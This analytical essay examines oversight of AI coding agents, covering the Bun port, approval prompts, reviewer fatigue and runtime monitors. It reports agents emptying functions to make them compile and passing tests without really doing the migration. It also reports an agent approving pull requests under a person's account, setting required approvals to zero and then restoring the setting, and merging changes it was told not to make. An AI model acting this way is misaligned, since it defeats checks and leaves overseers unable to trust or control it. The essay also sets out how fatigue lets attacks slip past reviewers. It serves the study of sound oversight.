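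Monperrus would also keep human review for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and security-critical parts of regulated systems. Agents would approve the rest, including small features, dependency updates, refactoring and bug fixes. Including bug fixes is questionable, because in CRBugBench the odds that an agent would find a bug were about half as high in a bug-fixing change as in one that added a feature, after adjusting for size and other factors. Yang, He and colleagues would allow review without people only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

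The loss of understanding may be the hardest objection to answer. Osmani says developers used to learn how a system fitted together by reading one another's changes, though no one planned it that way. Monperrus replies that agents can explain each change better than a busy colleague would. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

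But developers with too many changes to review may not read the explanations either, in which case they would learn nothing from them. Pair programming would also use up some of the time the company had saved. Monperrus's exceptions would still need people who understand the system well enough to judge its riskiest changes.

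## Software accepted on its tests: the Bun port and code that nobody reads

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner merged a change of about a million lines that AI agents had written in 11 days. It moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he accepted the change largely because it passed Bun's existing tests. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. Sumner, who created Bun, has an interest in the port's success because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model that wrote the code.

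Bun's Zig version had persistent memory bugs. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and a program can crash if they release it too early or twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port Bun to Rust by hand, and says the team would never have done it.

### How the agents divided the work

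The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other agents listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents, then tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

He used about 50 workflows, each a loop that handed out tasks to agents. Typically, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewing agents didn't see the author's reasoning, and their instructions told them to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once, in four stages:

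1. They translated every file, at up to 1,300 lines a minute, without trying to run anything.
2. They worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, grouped by component.
3. They got Bun's basic commands to start.
4. They fixed failing tests, first on one machine and then on all six of the platforms that Bun tests. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents working in the same folder disrupted one another's unfinished work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

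Some tests used so much memory or disk space that instructions weren't enough, so Sumner had the operating system limit what each test could use. The machine still crashed several times. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

### How much one person could read

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, says an engineer needs 30 minutes to review 500 lines thoroughly. At that speed, one person would need about 1,009 hours, or 25 working weeks, to review the 1,009,272 lines Sumner merged. At Cisco's more careful 400 lines an hour, it would take 63 weeks, and keeping up with the agents at their fastest would have taken 195 people. Checking the Rust against the original Zig would mean reading that code too.

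So Sumner couldn't have read all the code before he merged it. A full reading before release was possible, though it would have been expensive. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, dates the first stable Rust version to 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Five people reading full time at 400 lines an hour could have finished in 13 weeks. In practice, more people would have been needed, because few can read code carefully for 40 hours a week and this code was still changing.

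Sumner read "a lot of the code" next to the original, though he doesn't say how much. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the porting guide, and that the tests were really running, since a skipped test can look much like a passed one.

### Why a port suits this method

On Linux, Bun's test suite contains 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. According to Sumner, nobody deleted or skipped any of them for the port.

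The old program also helps where there are no tests. If it isn't clear what the new version should do with some input, a developer can run the old one on that input and compare the results. The AI reviewers could similarly check each Rust file against the Zig file it came from.

A line-by-line port also preserves much of what people know about the code. Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. Monperrus's critics worry that teams will stop understanding code they no longer review, but the Bun team already knew the design.

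Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that repeating this requires an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on the model. Many companies that want to port old software lack the first two.

Researchers have tried similar, smaller ports. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) covers eight programs of 11,000 to 84,000 lines, and found that running tests was necessary because comparing documentation and analysing the code missed some differences in behaviour. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes a more cautious method, used on a program of about 12,500 lines. Agents replaced one part at a time and kept the mix of old and new code working, so a failed test usually pointed to the latest replacement. Sumner avoided this method because it adds temporary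 code that somebody later has to remove.

Even for a port, the old program shows only what the software does, which may not be what it should do. Bun's agents copied at least one off-by-one error from the Zig version. One test also checked that Bun would return an error instead of crashing when given a file with 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file successfully, which was an improvement, but it failed the test because it didn't return the expected error.

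### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an instruction inside an "assert" check always runs. The Rust equivalent the agents chose is removed from the version that users receive, along with any instruction inside it. One of these checks contained an instruction that Bun needed, so a feature for updating web pages during development broke for some users while still working in the developers' own builds.

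Another regression came from a placeholder. The agents had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment that the number was a stand-in until a later phase. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests evidently didn't include a project that large. A person reading the comment could have seen that the work was unfinished. According to Sumner, two AI reviewers had examined every line, so either they both missed the placeholder or nobody followed up on it.

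More faults appeared after the stable release. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, list 202 fixes, at least 15 of them labelled as fixes for regressions from 1.4.0. One regression made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. The notes don't specify how many of the 15 came from the port, and version 1.4.0 also had many new features and rewritten networking code. Version 1.4.1 introduced two more regressions, according to the notes for Bun 1.4.2, so ordinary development was causing them too.

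Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. But some of these gains came from work the team did after the port, including better tools for finding leaks. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) points out that an aggressive restructuring of the Zig code might also have worked, and that nobody knows which would have been cheaper.

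Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, makes a more basic objection. He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests are good enough to catch everything in a million lines of "unreviewed" code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team. "Unreviewed" is too strong, given the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading, and Sumner says a change this large was bound to cause some regressions. But Kelley is right that tests which missed memory errors in Zig would miss similar ones in Rust. Bun depends on the Rust compiler to catch those, but the compiler can't detect errors such as a limit set to 64 instead of 2,048.

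The size of a test suite can also give false comfort. Suppose that Bun's 60,624 tests were a random sample of everything that people do with it. If all of them pass, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate p is below the value that solves

(1 − p)^60,624 = 0.05

which is about 0.005 per cent, or 49 failures in every million uses. But developers choose tests deliberately, and largely to cover problems they already know about. The calculation says nothing about a kind of project that no test resembles.

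Bun's team therefore used other checks before the stable release. They ran 11 rounds of AI security review and used a program called a fuzzer to test Bun's parsers on generated inputs 100 billion times. The fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Claude Code had also been using the Rust version since June, and Willison confirmed in July that his own copy did. Prisma, whose hosting service uses Bun, tested the port against failures it had seen in the Zig version, and Sumner quotes one of its engineers saying that the port handled them perfectly. Real use finds faults that tests miss, but only after those faults have affected users.

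### Passing every test without doing the task

When Sumner's agents emptied functions to make them compile, they satisfied the check he had given them and defeated its purpose. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) measures how often something similar happens when agents move whole programs to another language. It runs a fixed set of tests on the new program, and a separate audit looks at whether the agent has really migrated the code. A further stage then decides whether to accept programs that passed both. Here are the results for three of its 20 tasks, each attempted once by 26 combinations of model and settings:

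| Task | Passed every test | Passed the tests but failed the audit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to Rust | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| JavaScript to Rust | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to Zig | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the C to Rust task, all five programs that passed the tests failed the audit. One of them, written by Claude Opus 5, passed all 4,184 checks and met seven of the audit's eight criteria. It scored zero because it reproduced the C program's layout field by field in "unsafe" Rust, the part of the language where the compiler doesn't fully check how a program uses memory. No test of the program's behaviour could have revealed this, because the behaviour was correct. Programmers usually move from C to Rust so that the compiler will check memory use, and this version gave up much of that benefit.

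Bun's port was a close copy of the original too, but Sumner says only about 4 per cent of it is inside unsafe blocks, many of which call libraries in other languages. Still, a week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 uses of unsafe code. The blog post *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior* describes functions in the port that the compiler accepted as safe but that could misuse memory. Miri, a tool that checks for such errors as code runs, found the problem.

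### New software has no old version to copy

A company that wants a new invoicing program has nothing to compare it with. Somebody has to decide, for example, what happens when a customer returns one item from a discounted order. If nobody thinks of that case, no test will cover it, and the agent will choose an answer that nobody checks. Thoughtworks recommends writing the tests first, so that the agent can use them as its specification.

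An agent can write the tests as well, but if it has misunderstood the discount rule, the program and the tests may contain the same mistake. Thoughtworks also suggests mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in a program to check whether the tests fail. If the tool makes 1,000 errors, one at a time, and the tests still pass with 100 of them, those 100 show where the tests are weak. Mutation testing can't reveal that everyone forgot about returns, because there is no code for returns to put an error in.

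A company can also withhold some test scenarios from the agent that writes the code. An agent that can see a test might write code that handles only that example, for instance by returning the expected total for one invoice. A withheld scenario with different figures would expose this. But if the agent is told about each failure and tries again, it gradually learns what the withheld scenarios contain, so the company has to keep writing new ones.

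### Forbidding human review or requiring it

Some companies already build new software this way. Newman and colleagues say OpenAI and StrongDM have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM forbids people from reviewing code, whereas Sumner read part of the Bun port's code and investigated when the agents' output looked suspicious.

A ban has one advantage over token approval. When everyone knows that no person will read the code, nobody can treat a colleague's quick glance as a safeguard, and the company has a strong reason to improve its tests. But a ban also rules out the kind of reading that might have caught Bun's filename limit. Newman and her colleagues mention online criticism of the quality of code that such factories have published, but they give no defect rates, so it isn't clear how well the approach works.

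OWASP and Debian require human review of every pull request, citing security and human responsibility. Applying their rule strictly to Bun would require months of reading, or splitting the port into pieces small enough to review. Someone would also have to decide what counts as review. Sumner checked the reviewing agents and read a lot of the code himself, which is more than many approvers do, but he can't have examined every line.

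Requiring review doesn't ensure that anyone reads carefully either. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, people approved many changes without comment. A busy reviewer can comply with a review rule by clicking a button, unless the rule also limits how much each person may approve.

### What a proof adds

A test checks a program on particular inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input its specification allows. Rust's compiler offers a limited form of proof. It guarantees that a program won't use memory after releasing it, provided the code stays within the safe part of the language and any unsafe code it relies on is sound. Zig has a tool that helps find the same errors while a program runs, but AkitaOnRails notes that it "is not a theorem" because it can only find errors in code that a test runs.

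The much broader proofs that Kleppmann hopes AI will make practical still take a great deal of work. At the rate of the seL4 kernel proof, which he cites, proving Bun's original code correct would take about 1,200 person-years. The estimate is crude, since some kinds of code are easier to prove than others, but it gives a sense of how much AI would have to reduce the labor.

For a port, the specification could be very short:

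for every input x, new(x) = old(x)

A proof that the Rust version of Bun behaved the same as the Zig version would have ruled out regressions such as the crash on text with an odd number of bytes. It would also have guaranteed that the Rust version kept the Zig version's wrong answers. To correct those, someone would have to write down each right answer, which would make the specification longer.

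For new software, somebody has to write the whole specification, and it is easy to leave something out. A company might ask for a program to sort a list of payments and specify only that each payment in the result must be no larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list contains no payments in the wrong order, and a proof checker would correctly accept it. The specification also has to require that the result contain exactly the same payments as the original list, and the proof checker won't detect that this requirement is missing.

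## Asking a person to approve each action

Tests and proofs check the code an agent writes, but an agent can also do harm while it works. It might delete a folder, upload a password or run a script from the internet, and the finished code may show no trace of it. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which asks a person to approve each action.

### What the person sees

A language model produces only text. To run a command, it writes the command out, and a surrounding program, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, runs it and returns the result to the model. An approval prompt pauses the harness just before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the default at that time, which was to ask the user before every file write and shell command. The user could allow the action, refuse it or click "don't ask again".

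Approval prompts usually give the user little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial systems, found that most prompts show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine. Approving it allows everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show, whereas a code reviewer can at least read the changed lines.

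### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve most of them too, and these figures, like silent approvals of code, don't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at plans than at single commands, though some of those rejections must come from people who simply wanted something different.

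*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that as users gain experience, they tend to stop reviewing each action and let Claude run, but interrupt it more often. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from roughly 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among experienced ones. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time or can undo the damage.

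Many users also give permission in advance. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw.

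Independent evidence comes mainly from surveys. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64 per cent said they often did so. Having seven types makes that threshold easier to meet, and the share for any single type was at most 36 per cent.

Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this often, at 70 per cent compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. Heavier use might explain both their awareness and their habits, but the association remained after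 Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

### An experiment with a dangerous command

To test how well people judge approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command.

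Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind its "auto mode". This is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks those that look harmful or that the user hasn't authorised. It blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
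| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

In this test, requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 of the commands, only six more than the 937 the classifier would have stopped alone.

The testers also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, would explain this decline. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session, so testers who got through many prompts may also have differed from the rest.

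But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, may explain some of these approvals. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared, since they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. That lack of risk is the study's most serious weakness, because people might read more closely when a command could delete their own database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to support making auto mode the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026.

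Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm was overall.

The classifier also did worse on agents' real mistakes. In a test from Anthropic's earlier post, it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite a project's history. The user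 is the best person to ask what such a request covers, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* tries to work out how many actions a guard program should refer to a person. Its author, Emre Turan, assumes that a reviewer who has already handled n requests catches a dangerous action with probability

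r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, half of the dangerous actions after 50, and one in five from 65 onwards.

Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand and marked 83 as needing a person's approval or an outright block. In the simulation, the guard gives each action a risk score, refers those above a cut-off to the reviewer and lets the rest run. Lowering the cut-off lets fewer dangerous actions run unseen, but it also tires the reviewer, who then approves more of the dangerous actions that arrive later.

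| Capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same effect by sending harmless requests before a malicious one. In the simulation, when the guard refers 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless requests give the attack a 40 per cent chance of getting past the reviewer. When it refers 26 per cent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless requests before the attack has any chance.

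These results come from simulations on scored actions, with no human reviewers. As Turan says, they follow from the assumed fatigue curve. Two thirds of the actions are dangerous, whereas most of what a real agent does is harmless.

The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything matters most, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent. One of Turan's two guards refers five actions a day and the other refers 500. Suppose, using the testers' rates, that the reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. A reviewer who sees all 500 catches about 6.2 per cent of the dangerous ones, if they arrive evenly through the day. A reviewer who sees only five catches 17 per cent of the dangerous actions among them, but everything else runs unchecked. The guard that refers five is therefore safer only if those five include more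 than about 36 per cent of the dangerous actions (6.2/17). Even if that guard picks perfectly, the reviewer approves most of the dangerous actions it refers.

### Checking hard and still missing the defect

A person who has more time and can run the code still misses a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew at least basic Python each write six short functions with a coding agent. For two of the six functions, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the checks the researchers supplied. The participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The researchers also told them in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

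They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 failed cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often what they did couldn't have exposed the defect. For example, one function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would show this, because the balance should come to zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

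The participants were judging finished code, so the 39 per cent doesn't carry over to approval prompts. But someone who sees one line of a command has less information than they had. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent. Skill seemed to help, since beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

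### One record for different kinds of checking

An organisation's records may not show how much checking an approver did. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji is its technical lead and one of its three engineers. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how it protects clients' data. To show that it controlled changes to its software, it required each change to pass an automated check and be approved by someone other than its author before being merged into the main code base. GitHub, which hosts the code, enforced the rule.

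Excluding those from a program that updates dependencies, all 263 merges from 3 to 16 October 2026 met both conditions. In 71 of them (27 per cent), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. He ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and one of them reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals under his name. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried marks of an agent's work, so an agent had helped to write it and an agent had submitted the approval, although GitHub's record showed two people.

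Manji made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which. Nobody can therefore tell who decided each of the 71, and he warns against counting them all as missing human decisions.

The other engineers' approvals varied too. One of them described three kinds:

- Review agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings and made the decision.
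- After an update that left the change itself as it was, the engineer approved it again with "close to zero effort".
- The engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fixed a misleading figure. Both merged without the fix.

GitHub recorded all of these as ordinary approvals. The rule was meant to ensure that a second person examined each change, but it could only require approval from a second account. While every account belonged to one person who did their own reviewing, approval from a second account usually meant that a second person had examined the change. Once agents used the same accounts, the company could follow the rule without a second person examining anything. This case illustrates Rohde's complaint that the text of a rule stays the same while the world changes.

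Manji's account also had permission to change the rule. On 29 September, before the company enforced the rule consistently, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests.

This case comes from one small company, and the person describing it owned the account in question. He could examine his own agents' transcripts but not those on his colleagues' machines, so agents may have played a larger part in the other 192 merges than the records show.

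### Fewer prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people judge better when they see fewer prompts. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

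| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model screened first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with standing rules saw about 40 per cent fewer prompts and blocked fewer actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw every prompt. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel already protected, but the experiment can't confirm that.

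The study has other limits. A sensible person might welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The whole study took about 11 minutes, too little time for anyone to tire, so it doesn't show how fewer prompts would affect someone who has been approving commands all day.

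Yan's participants still blocked a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts they saw described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. This may have made the actions easier to judge, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell. A cheap experiment would settle this by showing people the same dangerous commands with and without a plain description.

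Developers have found several ways to reduce approval prompts, each with a drawback. A sandbox isolates the agent so it can do little damage, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability. Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one, though the agent may later depart from the plan. "Don't ask again" turns a single approval into a lasting rule. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

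Auto mode has the most direct evidence, although that evidence comes from its maker, Anthropic. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 of its employees' real actions, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route, and a person has to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode reduces the work of approving by handing most decisions to a machine, but it doesn't make people any better at the decisions they still make.

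### Planted errors, rotation and separate roles

A company could plant harmless test commands among the real prompts to see who is paying attention. Anthropic did this once per tester to measure attention, but none of these studies tried it as a regular practice. The closest evidence is from Dissanayake and colleagues, who showed participants after three tasks which of their solutions had failed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

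The effect of a single failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people were in the second situation. If it holds, a company would have to plant errors often, and each one would add to the number of prompts.

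Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating the people who supervise agents, training them to notice fatigue and adding pauses at important moments. They argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that supervision needs. They draw on research into other kinds of automation and report no trial of these measures with agents. Anthropic's figures suggest that rotation would help only to a limited extent. If fresh testers catch 17 per cent of dangerous commands and tired ones 5 per cent, perfect rotation would raise the catch rate by 12 percentage points, and supervisors would still miss five dangerous commands in six. Someone who has just taken over may also know less about what the agent is supposed to be doing.

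To separate roles, Manji proposes that agents have their own accounts, that only approvals from a list of named people count, and that no agent can change the rules it works under. No agent at Bashi had its own account during the study, so the case doesn't test this proposal. It does show that the platform can enforce rules about things it can check. Once the company left the rule switched on, nothing entered the main code base without an approval and a passing check. Separate accounts would make it possible to tell from the record that a person gave the approval, but that person might not have read any of the change. Manji therefore wants teams to write down what an approval means as well. For the engineer who worked with review agents, it meant having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not necessarily having read every line.

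## Rules that judge an agent's whole execution path

With an approval prompt, a person reviews one action at a time. With runtime enforcement, a program called a monitor checks each action instead, and it can take into account what the agent did earlier in the run. The monitor works in milliseconds and doesn't get tired, so people would only have to write the rules. Critics of fixed rules doubt that anyone can do that, because an agent may take more paths than a person could list.

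### A policy as a function

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) = probability that the action breaks the policy

- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far, with the input and output of each step.
- s* is the action the agent proposes, such as an email with its address and text.
- Σ is a record the organisation keeps across all its agents, for example of which agent has read which data.

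Suppose the agent with the quarterly report is about to email it to a client. One of the paper's sample policies, written with the EU AI Act in mind, rates data by sensitivity. If the most sensitive data the agent has read so far rates 7 out of 10, any external message scores 0.7. Depending on the score, the monitor lets the action through, pauses it (for instance to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task.

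Kaptein and his co-authors want the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision. A person or another language model can still be asked for a judgement, which becomes a step in the path that the policy can take into account.

An instruction in a prompt doesn't enforce anything in this sense. Telling a model "Never email customer data without approval" makes it less likely to propose such an email, but if it proposes one anyway, the instruction can't stop the harness from sending it. An agent that obeyed the instruction 99.9 per cent of the time would still break it in about 100 of every 100,000 cases.

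Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents, shows that penalties have a similar weakness. Suppose that a risky action usually earns the agent a reward G, but with probability ε it breaks a rule and costs a penalty M. An agent that maximises its expected reward will prefer the action to doing nothing whenever

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, or ε < G / (G + M)

With a reward of 1,000 and a penalty of one million, the agent accepts any risk below about one in 1,001. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

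Under ordinary access control, an agent without permission to send email can't use the email tool, whatever the model proposes. But most access control ignores what the agent has already done, so an agent allowed to read the financial database and send email can do both in either order.

The paper reports no experiment, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company whose monitoring product the paper describes. Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 per cent chance of a violation. Nobody yet has enough labelled runs to convert the scores into probabilities.

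The paper's method of combining policies can also mislead. The total score is

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If 20 policies each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would block. But the formula treats the policies as independent, and if all 20 react to the same unfamiliar email address, the true risk may be close to 5 per cent. Kaptein and his co-authors recommend running a new policy just to record its decisions before letting it block anything.

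### Two states for 10²⁰ paths

An agent under the rule "no external email after reading restricted data" might have ten possible actions, of which one reads restricted data, one sends an email outside the company, and eight do neither. Over 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of these actions. A program that checked a billion sequences every second would take about 3,200 years to check them all.

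The monitor doesn't need the list. It only has to remember whether the agent has read restricted data yet, so it has two states, "clean" and "exposed":

| State | Agent reads restricted data | Agent emails outside | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, then switch to exposed | Allow | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Block | Allow |

Suppose the agent starts clean, searches the web, emails a client, reads a restricted file, draws a chart and then tries to email the client again. The monitor allows the first four actions and blocks the fifth. It makes each decision with one table lookup and needs one bit of memory, whether the run has 20 steps or 20,000.

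It is even possible to count the sequences that comply. In 9²⁰ of them, the agent never reads restricted data. In the others, it reads some for the first time at one of the 20 steps. Each step before that has nine permitted choices (anything except reading restricted data), and so does each step after it (anything except emailing outside). That makes 9¹⁹ sequences for each possible first reading:

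9²⁰ + 20 × 9¹⁹ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹

The monitor would let about 39 per cent of all the sequences run to the end and would block an email in the other 61 per cent, even though nobody had listed the sequences. Whoever writes a fixed rule therefore has to know which combination is dangerous, but doesn't have to list the paths by which an agent might reach it.

Other rules need slightly more memory. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. They say this is enough for all their sample policies.

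But a monitor can easily store too little. One of those policies blocks external actions by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. Taken literally, the policy would let one approval unlock every later external action, including emails the approver never saw. To prevent this, the monitor would have to record what the person had approved.

### What a monitor can't enforce by stopping a run

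The two-state monitor is an adaptation of an example in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. He proved that any such policy must meet three conditions:

1. It must be possible to judge each run by itself, without knowing what the program would have done in other runs.
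2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties in computer science. Roughly, they require that some particular bad thing never happens.

The rule "the agent must eventually send the client a report" isn't a safety property, because the agent might still send the report no matter how long it has waited. So there is no step at which the monitor should stop the agent, and stopping it would guarantee that no report went out. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money, and a monitor can block every action except delivery but can't make the seller deliver.

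Meeting the three conditions isn't always enough either. If the report is due within an hour, an agent that misses the deadline breaks the rule at a definite moment, but the monitor can't keep the deadline from passing.

*More Enforceable Security Policies*, a later paper by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, describes more powerful monitors that can suppress an action or insert extra ones and let the program continue. For example, if every external email must be logged, such a monitor can write the log entry itself. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) explains that monitors with both powers can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. These powers help when the missing step is mechanical, like a log entry, but not when it is a good report.

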